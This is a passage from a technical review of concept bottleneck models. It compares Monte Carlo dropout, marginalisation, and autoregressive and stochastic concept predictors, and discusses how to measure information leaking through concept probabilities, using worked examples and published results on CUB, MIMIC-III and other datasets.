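Even without leakage, a vote share of 0.8 doesn't mean the concept is present 80% of the time. Suppose 60% of expert annotators would call a certain beak pointed, and a well-trained network gives it a probability close to 0.60 on every pass. Every pass exceeds 0.5, so the vote share is 1 even though the input is ambiguous. The vote share measures only how stable the network's thresholded answer is across passes. Votes split when dropout moves the logit across zero, which depends on how close the logit is to zero and how easily dropout moves it.

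How easily dropout moves the logit depends partly on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) objects that an arbitrary probability, the chance that a neuron stays on, controls the range of networks that the method samples from. The best rate also differs between tasks. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10 but performed badly on ImageNet, where the experimenters switched to 0.05. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives this dependence as the main reason the method's estimates are less well calibrated than those from an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks.

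Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty estimates may depend less on the amount of training data than they should. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating every training example, even many times, leaves the distribution of dropout outputs unchanged. The paper calls this result somewhat contrived, and real datasets grow by adding new examples. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout on a chest x-ray classifier for eight findings, with 137,593 training images. The uncertainty estimates tracked how well the classifier generalised as the size of the training set changed, and they flagged predictions that were confident but prone to error. The classifier was not a CBM, but the result suggests that dropout can provide useful information about what a network has failed to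 learn.

The network of Lockhart and colleagues may be a weak case for this because it has only one hidden layer. For such networks with ReLU activations, Foong and Burt (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that there are simple cases where Monte Carlo dropout cannot give substantially higher uncertainty between two well-separated regions of low uncertainty. Votes can still split between the regions, since the average logit may cross zero there even if its spread stays the same. But then the split reflects the position of the boundary, so two tight clusters on either side of it could get the same split votes as two clusters that overlap.

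Mukherjee and colleagues provide more direct evidence about ambiguity, though for text. They measured how well different uncertainty estimates matched annotator disagreement about concepts such as food and service in restaurant reviews. Estimates from a standard CBM had a correlation of 0.298 with disagreement, and adding Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes raised it only to 0.324. One of their own models reached 0.742, but it had the advantage of a separate output trained to predict disagreement. Still, the small gain from dropout suggests that variation between passes adds little information about which inputs people find ambiguous.

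### Tests on medical images

No published test of the vote-averaging method appears to have measured leakage on photographs or medical scans. Only the digit task uses real images, and its concepts are rarely very ambiguous.

The closest later work is *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, by Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2025). Their classifier queries concepts one at a time and receives a yes-or-no answer to each. In their best-performing version, each concept's uncertainty is kept separate from its answer and affects only which concept the classifier queries next. They estimated this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and tested whether it could identify wrong concept answers in five sets of medical images.

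Monte Carlo dropout told right answers from wrong ones better than the entropy of an ordinary single prediction did on all five datasets. On skin lesions from Derm7pt, the AUC for this task was 84.6% with dropout and 74.6% with entropy. The gap was larger for breast ultrasound (91.0% and 71.3%) and negligible for blood cells (90.4% and 90.2%).

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues suggest that dropout does better because it captures uncertainty from both ambiguity in the image and gaps in what the model has learned. They measure the first as the average of p(1 − p) over the passes and the second as the variance of p between passes, then add the two. But the sum always equals p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability, so the variation between passes cancels out. Two images with an average of 0.6 both get an uncertainty of 0.24, whether the passes agree closely or differ widely. The improvement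 over entropy therefore probably comes from averaging the probabilities, which tends to make predictions more reliable.

This supports Monte Carlo dropout as a way to find doubtful concept labels in real images, but it isn't evidence for vote shares, since their measure averages probabilities, not votes. They also didn't test for leakage. The final classifier receives only binary answers, but the probabilities influence which questions the model selects, and that choice could carry some information about the diagnosis.

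## Averaging the label prediction over possible binary concepts

Monte Carlo dropout averages a concept's thresholded labels before the label predictor runs. Marginalisation instead runs the label predictor on different patterns of zeros and ones, then averages the predictions, weighting each by its pattern's probability. The label predictor never receives a fractional value such as 0.6, but uncertainty about the concepts still affects the final prediction.

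### The sum and a worked example

Let c be a complete pattern of zeros and ones, with one entry per concept. The rules of probability give

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × p(y | c, x),

where the sum runs over all possible patterns. A CBM's label predictor doesn't receive the photograph x, so it supplies p(y | c) in place of p(y | c, x):

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × p(y | c).

An ordinary concept predictor gives a probability for each concept, not for each pattern, so the usual last step is to multiply these probabilities: p(c | x) = Πₖ p(cₖ | x). In *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) state that this formula assumes the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label and are independent of one another given the input. They consider both assumptions mild and give the example of a traffic sign, whose shape, colour and symbol together determine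 its class and are all clear from the image, but both assumptions are less safe for a bird that is half hidden.

Suppose two independent concepts are each present with probability 0.6, and the label predictor is σ(10(c₁ + c₂) − 15). Its output is close to 1 when both concepts are present and close to 0 otherwise.

| Pattern (c₁, c₂) | Probability of pattern | Label prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
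| (1, 1) | 0.36 | 0.9933 | 0.3576 |
| (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.0067 | 0.0016 |
| (0, 1) | 0.24 | 0.0067 | 0.0016 |
| (0, 0) | 0.16 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The products add up to 0.361. Thresholding sets both concepts to 1 and gives 0.993. Feeding in the probabilities gives σ(12 − 15), or 0.047. The same two networks can therefore make the label somewhat unlikely, nearly certain or very unlikely, depending on how the designer connects them.

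Of the three values, only 0.361 is the label probability implied by the concept predictor and label predictor together. The concept predictor gives a probability of 0.36 that both concepts are present, and under the label predictor the label holds almost exactly when they are. The label would have probability 0.993 if both concepts were certain to be present. The value 0.047 is the label predictor's output at (0.6, 0.6), which corresponds to no possible bird and which a label predictor trained on true concepts has never received as input.

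Changing the label predictor to σ(20(c₁ + c₂) − 25) shows how arbitrary that height is. The new curve differs from the old one by less than 0.01 on the four binary patterns, so training on true concepts gives little reason to prefer either. The marginalised prediction changes only from 0.361 to 0.363, but the prediction from soft labels rises from 0.047 to 0.269. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch between training and use among the weaknesses of independent training. Marginalisation removes the part caused by fractional inputs, but unfamiliar binary patterns can still cause a mismatch.

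If the label predictor's output were a plain weighted sum of the concepts, soft labels and marginalisation would give the same prediction, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The sigmoid breaks this equality. Sequential training can bring the two predictions closer, because the label predictor learns which label usually goes with concept values such as (0.6, 0.6), but it also learns to use leaked information.

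### Drawing patterns at random

With 112 concepts, the sum has too many terms to compute, so a program averages over randomly drawn patterns instead. In the example above, each draw gives either about 0.99 or less than 0.01, so the standard error is about 0.21 with five draws and 0.03 with the 200 that Havasi and colleagues use. The image network runs only once per photograph, so extra draws add little computation. Vandenhirtz and colleagues used 100 and estimate that sampling changed the amount of computation by no more than 0.1%.

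The sum can be computed exactly when there are few patterns. Chen and colleagues reduce the number by grouping mutually exclusive concepts into one attribute. Replacing fifteen yes-or-no belly colours with a single "belly colour" attribute reduces 32,768 patterns to 15 values. One can also explain a prediction by reporting which combination contributed most to the predicted class. In the two-concept example, the pattern (1, 1) contributes 99% of the 0.361. However, Chen and colleagues finish by training both parts together on the label, which again rewards leakage.

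### How much an average can leak

Havasi and colleagues write that hard CBMs avoid leakage by passing only binary concepts to the label predictor. That is true of each run of the label predictor, but the average prediction over runs depends on the concept probabilities, which can carry extra information.

In the long-beak example, annotators ticked "long beak" for 73% of one species and 98% of the other, and the concept predictor outputs those two probabilities. A label predictor trained on the ticks gives the second species a probability of 0.573 if the concept is present and 0.069 if it is absent. Marginalisation then gives the second species a probability of 0.437 for every bird of the first species and 0.563 for every bird of the second. Choosing the more probable species is therefore always correct, whereas predicting from the ticks is at most 63% accurate, and predicting after thresholding,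 which sets the concept to 1 for both species, is only 50% accurate.

This happens because the first assumption fails. The photograph shows the beak's length, which the yes-or-no concept omits, so 0.437 isn't the true probability of the species given the photograph. The model's predictions are always right here, but its confidence never exceeds 56%.

Marginalisation limits how much a small difference in concept probabilities can change the label prediction. When the concepts are drawn independently, changing one concept's probability by δ changes the label's probability by at most δ. In the cat-and-dog example, "fur" and "tail" each differed by 0.04 between the animals, so the averaged prediction could differ by at most 0.08. With the same differences, the soft label predictor's output changed from almost 0 to almost 1. Averaging is much safer than passing on probabilities, but it lacks the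 exact guarantee of a single thresholded pattern.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Multiplying separate probabilities goes wrong when concepts constrain one another. Suppose a bird's wing is either red or black, and glare makes the two equally likely. A concept predictor that gives each colour 0.5 is right about each, but independent draws produce the wrong combinations:

| Wing | True probability | Share of independent draws |
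|---|---|---|
| Red only | 50% | 25% |
| Black only | 50% | 25% |
| Both | 0% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 25% |

Half the draws describe a wing that cannot exist. The label predictor had no such examples in training, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, and these arbitrary outputs make up half the average. If five body parts were in doubt like this, only one draw in 32 would be possible. Confident predictions cause much less trouble, because with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, about 98% of draws are possible.

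Havasi and colleagues point out that a soft label predictor can learn to interpret the probabilities of mutually exclusive concepts. A hard predictor receives a single draw at a time, so it cannot tell when the draw came from a pair of exclusive concepts with uncertain probabilities. Part of the accuracy gap between soft and hard models may therefore come from relations between the concepts rather than from a hidden code for the species.

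Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, give the exact amount by which predicting the concepts separately raises the lowest loss a model can reach on the concepts and the label together. This amount is the concepts' conditional total correlation, which is the sum of their individual entropies minus the entropy of the whole pattern, all given the input. For the wing, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

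The theorem doesn't determine how much label accuracy falls. In the paper's tests on eight text datasets, a model that predicts concepts along a graph of dependencies beat one without dependencies by 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points. But its label predictor also reads the text directly, so those gains don't show what a strict bottleneck would achieve.

### Predicting concepts one after another

The remedy of Havasi and colleagues is to predict the concepts in a fixed order and let each prediction depend on the values already drawn:

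p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1}).

They call this an autoregressive concept predictor. For the wing, the program first draws a value for "red", which is 1 with probability 0.5. If "red" is 1, the probability of "black" falls to about 0, and if "red" is 0, it rises to about 1, so every draw describes a possible wing. In the bird model, each concept has its own small network, which takes the image network's features and the earlier concepts as input. The formula is valid for any order of the concepts, but a wrong early draw can cause errors in the later networks' predictions.

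Interventions need extra work, because a person may correct a concept after the program has drawn the ones before it. Suppose the program draws "red" before "black", and a user confirms that the wing is black. Simply setting "black" to 1 would leave half the draws with a wing that is both colours.

Havasi and colleagues therefore weight each draw by the probability the model gave to the user's value, given the concepts drawn before it. In draws with a red wing, the model gave "black" a probability near 0, so those draws get almost no weight. In draws without red, the probability was near 1, so they keep nearly all their weight. Once the weights are divided by their total, nearly all the weight is on draws where the wing is black and not red, so correcting "black" has also changed "red", which came earlier in the order.

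The method is least reliable when the model was confidently wrong, which is when a correction matters most. If the model had given "red" a probability of 0.99, only about two of the 200 draws would have a wing that isn't red, and the prediction would depend almost entirely on those two. In about 13% of cases, there would be no such draws.

### Results on hospital records and birds

Havasi and colleagues tested their models on CUB and on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which alerts staff to abnormal vital signs that often come before a cardiac arrest. The records cover 796,250 time points from 17,289 patients. The task uses 22 concepts, such as "severe hypotension", which adds 3 to the score, and "mild fever", which adds 1. The records had no concept labels, so the researchers created them synthetically. They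 treat both the CUB and MIMIC-III concept sets as complete.

The concept columns below give the share of test cases in which the model got every concept right at once.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: label | CUB: all concepts | CUB: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
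| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, marginalised | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The hospital records give the cleanest test of marginalisation, because the soft independent model and the ordinary hard model have the same kinds of network, were trained for the same 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and are equally accurate on the concepts. Averaging over binary patterns instead of feeding in the probabilities raised label accuracy from 45.9% to 46.6%. This small gain is well outside the variation between runs. The autoregressive model gained another 1.9 points, which made it more accurate than every soft model.

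The bird results look more dramatic. The autoregressive model came within a point of the best soft model's label accuracy, and it got all 112 concepts right in 81.4% of photographs, against 47.9%. However, the soft models used a linear label predictor and trained for 60 epochs. The hard models used a two-layer network with 200 hidden units and trained for longer, with 150 epochs for the ordinary model and 200 for the autoregressive one.

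The table suggests that these differences matter. The soft independent model and the ordinary hard model both train a concept predictor of the same design on concepts alone. Marginalising afterwards cannot improve that predictor, yet it gets every concept right in 48.1% of photographs for the soft model and 68.0% for the hard one. Longer training is the most likely cause. The gap in species accuracy between these two models, 72.8% against 79.5%, is therefore poor evidence that marginalisation helps. The comparison between the two hard models is fairer, since they have the same label predictor and differ less in training time.

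Scoring all the concepts at once also favours the autoregressive design. For the ambiguous wing, a model that guesses "red, not black" gets both concepts right half the time and both wrong half the time. A model that guesses each colour separately also gets half the individual labels right, but it gets both right only a quarter of the time. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues scored CUB concepts individually, the autoregressive model got 95.3% of them right and an ordinary hard model got 95.0%. Most of the improvement in the joint score probably comes from mistakes being concentrated in fewer photographs.

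For the intervention curves, Havasi and colleagues corrected the concepts one group at a time. Each group was one of five vital signs in the hospital records and a set of related attributes, such as wing colours, in the bird data. On both datasets, corrections harmed the sequential soft model and most of the joint soft models, but improved the independent soft model and both hard models. The autoregressive model did best throughout.

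In those curves, the models that improved were the ones whose label predictors learned from true concepts, including the one that takes soft labels. The curves therefore support independent training at least as much as binary inputs.

### A side channel and a completeness score

The autoregressive design doesn't help when the concept set is incomplete. For that case, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled binary units, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. During training, the label predictor receives the true concepts and random draws of these units. They train through these draws with the REINFORCE estimator, which makes draws that helped the label predictor more likely and the others less likely.

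The model can also predict the label without the side channel. A small extra network learns to predict the unlabelled units from the concepts alone. Averaging the label prediction over these predicted values gives a result that depends only on the named concepts. A hospital could then choose between the more accurate prediction and the one that the concepts fully explain.

Comparing the two predictions also gives a completeness score, which is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain:

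C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

C is 1 if the photograph adds no information about the label beyond what the true concepts provide, and 0 if the concepts provide none. In the earlier example of crows and cardinals, a "red plumage" label that was wrong 10% of the time gave 0.53 bits of information about the species. If the photograph determines the species, the total is 1 bit, so C = 0.53.

Havasi and colleagues estimate both quantities from the model's own predictions, so the score depends on how much the side channel has learned. A low score is more informative than a high one, because if the unlabelled units learned nothing, the two predictions would be the same and C would be 1, even for a very incomplete concept set.

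In their experiments, the score rose towards 1 as they added concept groups. On CUB, it reached 1 before the accuracy of predicting species from the true concepts had peaked. They explain this with concepts that are known but not visible in the photograph, such as the colour of a hidden belly. The true values of these concepts still help predict the species.

With some concept groups missing, the side-channel model was as accurate as a soft joint model with λ = 1. Without its side channel, it was about as accurate as a hard model that never had one. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel captures exactly the information that leaks in the soft model. Equal accuracy isn't enough to show this, because two models can reach the same score with different information. The soft model they chose also wasn't the most accurate one, since it was seven points behind the model with λ = 0.1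 on the full bird concepts.

Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel could carry the label by itself and make interventions useless. That didn't happen here. On the hospital records, interventions worked equally well regardless of how many concept groups the model had trained on. On CUB, they worked less well with one or two groups but caught up as the number of groups grew.

### Modelling correlated concepts together

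Drawing 112 concepts in sequence is slow. The Stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues draws them all together from a multivariate normal distribution over their logits. For each photograph, the network outputs an average logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which records how the logits vary together. The program draws a set of logits, converts them to probabilities with the sigmoid, draws a 0 or 1 for each concept and runs the label predictor. It repeats this many times and averages the label predictions.

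A correction now spreads to related concepts through a standard formula. Suppose the logits for "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" each have an average of −0.4 and a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. A user confirms that the bird is mainly yellow, which raises that logit by 3. The average logit for the crown then rises by 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, from −0.4 to 1.85. At these averages, the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.40 to 0.86.

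The size of that first step matters. Koh and colleagues set a confirmed concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its training logits. If the model was already more confident than that, this rule would lower the logit and move the related concepts in the wrong direction too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search for the best value within a 99% confidence region and allow movement only towards the user's answer.

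A normal distribution over the logits can make an impossible combination rare, but it can't rule it out. If the two logits for the red-or-black wing are exact opposites, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, about 7.5% of draws would still have both colours, compared with 25% for independent draws. An autoregressive predictor could learn to bring this share close to zero.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared the designs using the same image network for each dataset and a linear label predictor throughout. The table gives the average accuracy on individual concepts, then label accuracy.

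| Model | Synthetic data | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 61.4%; 58.4% | 95.0%; 67.7% | 85.5%; 69.7% |
| Autoregressive | 62.2%; 59.6% | 95.3%; 69.2% | 85.3%; 68.9% |
| Stochastic, one covariance for all inputs | 61.6%; 58.4% | 95.0%; 68.2% | 85.9%; 70.7% |
| Stochastic, covariance for each input | 62.4%; 59.0% | 95.2%; 69.9% | 86.0%; 71.7% |

Modelling the dependencies raises label accuracy by about two points at most, and the autoregressive model does slightly worse than the ordinary hard model on CIFAR-10. The comparison is imperfect because the autoregressive model's two parts were trained independently, while those of the other models were trained jointly, and joint training can reward leakage even through binary draws.

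With a covariance matrix for each input, the stochastic model's concept probabilities were better calibrated than the ordinary hard model's on all three datasets. Its expected calibration error was 1.9% on CUB, 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 15.6% on the synthetic data. The autoregressive model had a lower error on the synthetic data, at 13.5%.

The stochastic models had a clearer advantage under interventions. Vandenhirtz and colleagues first corrected the concepts with predicted probabilities nearest 0.5, and these models improved much faster than the others over the first corrections. The autoregressive model matched or overtook them only when nearly every concept had been corrected. A person using the classifier is unlikely to check all 112 concepts, so the first few corrections matter more.

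### Computing costs and later versions

Havasi and colleagues report approximate training times on one V100 graphics processor. Multiplying the time per epoch by the number of epochs gives these totals:

| Model | Hospital records | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 8 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Hard, marginalised | 9 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| Hard, autoregressive | 58 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Autoregressive with side channel | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

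On CUB, an epoch takes about as long for the ordinary hard model as for the soft ones, so its total training time is higher only because it trains for more epochs. The autoregressive design slows training relatively more on the hospital records, where the rest of the network is tiny. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that it also took 15 times as long as an ordinary hard model to process the CUB test set, while the stochastic model took about as long as the ordinary one. The stochastic model's weakness is memory use, because the size of its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts.

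In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) freeze a trained CBM and train only a small added module that predicts the covariances. On CUB, training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with 2.3 hours for training a stochastic model from scratch. Species accuracy was 68.4% with the module, 67.4% for the original CBM and 65.5% for the stochastic model trained from scratch. The stochastic model trained from scratch was less accurate than the CBM here, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues found the same type of model more accurate, which suggests that any gain before corrections is small and depends on the training run.

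Both stochastic versions did better than the original model under interventions, in line with the 2024 results. Hoffmann and colleagues got the best species accuracy over the whole series of corrections by also simulating corrections during training. That took 3.9 hours, longer than training from scratch, so the method saves time only without this step. Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly, which could be useful if a regulator had already approved that model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method only on CUB.

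*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) combines the stochastic model with a side channel. The model draws 20 unlabelled binary units from the same normal distribution as the concepts, so correcting a concept can also update the units related to it. In the side channel of Havasi and colleagues, the unlabelled units depend only on the photograph. The new design follows Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 argument that some leakage is benign.

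They tested it on CUB with the concept set cut from 112 to 22, and on the animal photographs of AwA2 with the set cut from 85 to 9:

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Stochastic with side channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

Modelling the dependencies between the remaining concepts barely helped, because it cannot supply missing information. The side channel added 19 points on CUB and 23 on AwA2. The AwA2 result was well above that of a linear classifier given the true concepts, so the extra units must carry information that the nine concepts lack. With the full concept sets, the side channel added less than one point on either dataset.

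Twenty extra binary units are more than enough to encode the species, so the label predictor could in principle ignore the concepts. Marcou and colleagues discourage this by adding a second label loss, computed with every concept set to its true value. Without that loss, correcting more concepts hardly changed the species accuracy of a model with 500 extra units. With it, corrections helped about equally with 20 units and with 500. They caution that the learned covariances between concepts and extra units may be weak, in which case correcting a concept would barely update those units.

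## Measuring leakage and separating it from honest uncertainty

Unlike a side channel, which carries extra information in unnamed units, leakage carries it in units named after concepts, so a designer has to measure it to detect it. The available measures differ in what they count, and all of them can wrongly count a model's real uncertainty about a concept as leakage.

### Comparing accuracies

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap between soft and hard labels, A_soft − A_hard, which Mahinpei and colleagues suggested as a warning sign. It requires only two trained models and a test set. However, results from Ragkousis and Parbhoo show that the gap depends on the label predictor as well as the soft labels. They predicted handwritten digits from concepts such as length and thickness, bird species from 45 of the 112 CUB concepts, and whether intensive-care patients would recover. Their label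 predictors were a decision tree and Entropy-Net, a neural network that also produces logical rules. The table gives label accuracy.

| Label predictor and data | Hard | Soft, independent | Soft, sequential | Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, digits | 47.2% | 47.2% | 48.4% | – |
| Tree, birds | 46.5% | 46.5% | 55.6% | – |
| Tree, patients | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% | – |
| Entropy-Net, digits | 46.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 98.2% |
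| Entropy-Net, birds | 56.1% | 53.7% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| Entropy-Net, patients | 82.7% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 83.7% |

The first three columns use the same concept predictor, so their soft labels hold the same extra information. The gap for the independent model is exactly zero when the label predictor is a tree. A tree trained on zeros and ones normally splits each concept at 0.5, so passing it a probability gives the same result as thresholding that probability first. On the digits, the sequential gap is about 1 point with the tree and 6 points with Entropy-Net. The gap therefore measures how much a particular label predictor gains from soft labels, including any legitimate gain from allowing for concept errors.

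A second measure compares the model with the best possible use of the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max(A_model − A_optimal, 0),

where A_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that receives the true concept values. In the long-beak example, the annotators' ticks allow at most 62.5% accuracy and the soft sequential model reaches 100%, so Λ is 0.375. Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, which can exceed the limit without any leakage through the concepts.

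A positive Λ is strong evidence of leakage, because no honest use of the concept values could produce it, but a Λ of zero is only weak evidence against leakage. If every species in CUB has its own pattern of voted concepts, A_optimal is 100% and no model can exceed it, however much it leaks. The same problem affects the two Shapes3d models of Parisini and colleagues described earlier. Both had perfect label accuracy, as did a hard model, so the soft–hard gap and Λ are both zero, even though one of the two failed badly when it received the true concept values.

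On real data, A_optimal is also unknown, so researchers usually substitute the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true concepts. If that classifier is too simple, Λ comes out too high. In one synthetic task from Parisini and colleagues, the concepts fully determine the label, so A_optimal is 100%, but a linear classifier given the true concepts reached only 68.7%. A soft model with a linear label predictor reached 77.6%. Λ would therefore be about 0.09 relative to the linear classifier and zero relative to the true optimum. The linear classifier is the more useful reference here, even though it underestimates A_optimal, because the soft labels probably did leak information that made up for the linear predictor's limits.

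### Information beyond the true concepts

The conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c) avoids accuracy altogether. It can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label once the true concepts are known, and the second is the uncertainty once the predicted concepts are known too. Neither can be calculated directly from a finite dataset, and two groups have proposed ways to estimate the difference between them.

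Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees. Training one tree on hard labels and another on soft labels and comparing them doesn't work well, because the two trees may split the data in entirely different ways. They instead start with a tree trained on the true concepts and let it grow until any further split would leave too few examples in a group. For each final group, or leaf, they then try to grow a further tree, this time replacing the concepts already used on the way to that leaf with their calibrated probabilities. The minimum group size stays the same. If the group can now be split, they attribute the split to information in the probabilities and take the resulting drop in uncertainty as the leakage:

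leakage ≈ H(y_s) − (|s₁|/|s|) H(y_s₁) − (|s₂|/|s|) H(y_s₂),

where s is the group before the split, s₁ and s₂ are the two parts, and |s| is the number of examples in s.

Suppose a leaf holds 50 photographs of each of two woodpecker species, and a cutoff on one concept's probability puts 40 of the first species and 10 of the second on one side. The split reduces uncertainty about the species from 1 bit to about 0.72, a gain of about 0.28 bits of information.

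This method has the advantage of locating the leak. In a small test with the digits 6, 8 and 9, the hard tree had fifteen leaves, and a sequential model's probabilities could split only three of them further. The largest gain was in a leaf split on the probability that the digit was long, which added 0.230 bits of information and raised accuracy there from 45% to 58%. A joint model's probabilities could split six leaves, and the same leaf gained 0.968 bits and reached 81% accuracy. On CUB, the total gain over all leaves fell as Ragkousis and Parbhoo added concepts, which agrees with other evidence that incomplete concept sets encourage leakage.

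The total is likely to be too low, though. On the bird data, the extra splits raised the hard tree's accuracy from 46.5% to 47.4%, only about a tenth of the way to the 55.6% reached by an unrestricted tree trained on soft labels. Some of the remaining gap is probably legitimate correction of concept errors, but some may be leakage that the method misses because it covers only concepts already used in each leaf. The estimate can also be too high, because a leaf fixes only the concepts on its path, whereas the formula conditions on all of them. Information that another true concept would have supplied may therefore be counted as leakage.

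Makonnen and colleagues estimate the same quantity with two ordinary classifiers. Classifier b predicts the label from the true concepts, and classifier a predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses on N examples:

I(y; ĉ | c) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [ ln pₐ(yᵢ | ĉᵢ, cᵢ) − ln p_b(yᵢ | cᵢ) ].

If classifier b always gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and classifier a gives it 0.8, the estimate is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 nats. Both classifiers need calibrated probabilities, since overconfidence raises the log loss even when the available information is the same. Makonnen and colleagues use temperature scaling to calibrate them.

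Their main test used synthetic data in which they could control the leak. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features, some of which determined the concepts. They built the "predicted" concepts by formula, mixing in other features that also influenced the label. When more features determined the true concepts, fewer were left to leak, and the estimate fell as it should in nearly all settings. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable results among three types of classifier. A preliminary test on jointly trained soft models also gave the results they expected.

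These tests support using the estimate to rank models. They are weaker evidence that an estimate of 0.3 nats means 0.3 nats of leakage, because they compared the estimate with the number of leaked features, not with the true mutual information. Some estimates were negative, which mutual information cannot be. A classifier's log loss is, on average, at least as high as the true uncertainty, and the excess may differ between the two classifiers. Suppose the true uncertainty is 1.0 nats given classifier b's inputs and 0.9 given classifier a's. If b reaches a loss of 1.05 and a, which has more inputs to learn from, reaches only 1.10, the estimate is −0.05 although the true leakage is 0.1. The negative estimates all came from the smallest datasets, where this error is largest.

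### Scoring each concept separately

A single total doesn't tell a radiologist which concept to distrust. Parisini and colleagues therefore score the concepts one at a time. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) score compares how much a predicted concept and its true value each reveal about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Dividing by H(y) puts the score between 0 and 1. The model's CTL is the average of this score over its concepts. In the long-beak example, the soft label carries the full 1 bit of information about the species and the ticks carry 0.11 bits, so the CTL is 0.89.

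Their interconcept leakage (ICL) score asks whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The model's ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). The two are related but have separate clinical definitions. A unit labelled "grade" that also encodes the stage would mislead a doctor even if it revealed nothing else about the outcome.

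The mutual information estimator uses the distances between each example and its three nearest neighbours, which works for probabilities and logits as well as binary values. The normalisation in the ICL is less reliable, because a continuous variable does not have a finite entropy in the sense that a binary one does, so the score depends partly on how the program estimates that entropy.

CTL is easier to estimate than I(y; ĉ | c), but it can miss leakage in two ways. For a single concept, the rules of mutual information give

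I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ).

The last term is the label information in the true concept that the prediction has lost. A poor concept predictor can therefore leak a lot and still score zero, if its mistakes lose as much information as the leak adds. The other problem is that leaked information can be spread over several units. Suppose a model gives fur a probability of 0.97 or 0.93 at random, then gives tail the same number for cats and the other number for dogs. Neither unit alone reveals anything about the animal, and the two are independent of each other, so both scores miss the leak. Together, the units identify every animal, though a label predictor would need to be more flexible than a linear one to use this code.

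ICL can also be positive when the predictor is honest. Suppose two concepts are independent and half the photographs are too blurred to show either. An honest predictor gives both concepts 0.5 in every blurred photograph and predicts both correctly with certainty in every sharp one. The two outputs share one bit of information, which is whether the photograph is blurred. Each output has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the ICL is 0.67, although the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

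Parisini and colleagues state that hard models have no leakage by definition. In their tests, where the concepts follow exactly from the input, both scores stayed close to zero for hard models. With noisy labels, a hard model can score well above zero. In the version of the beak example where annotators tick "long beak" for 40% of one species and 98% of the other, the hard label identifies the species every time, but the ticks carry only 0.34 bits of information about the species. The CTL of that hard label is therefore 0.66.

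### How well the scores predict the effect of corrections

Leakage matters in practice partly because it spoils interventions, so a useful score should predict that damage. Parisini and colleagues measure it with an intervention score:

S_int = A_reference − A_corrected.

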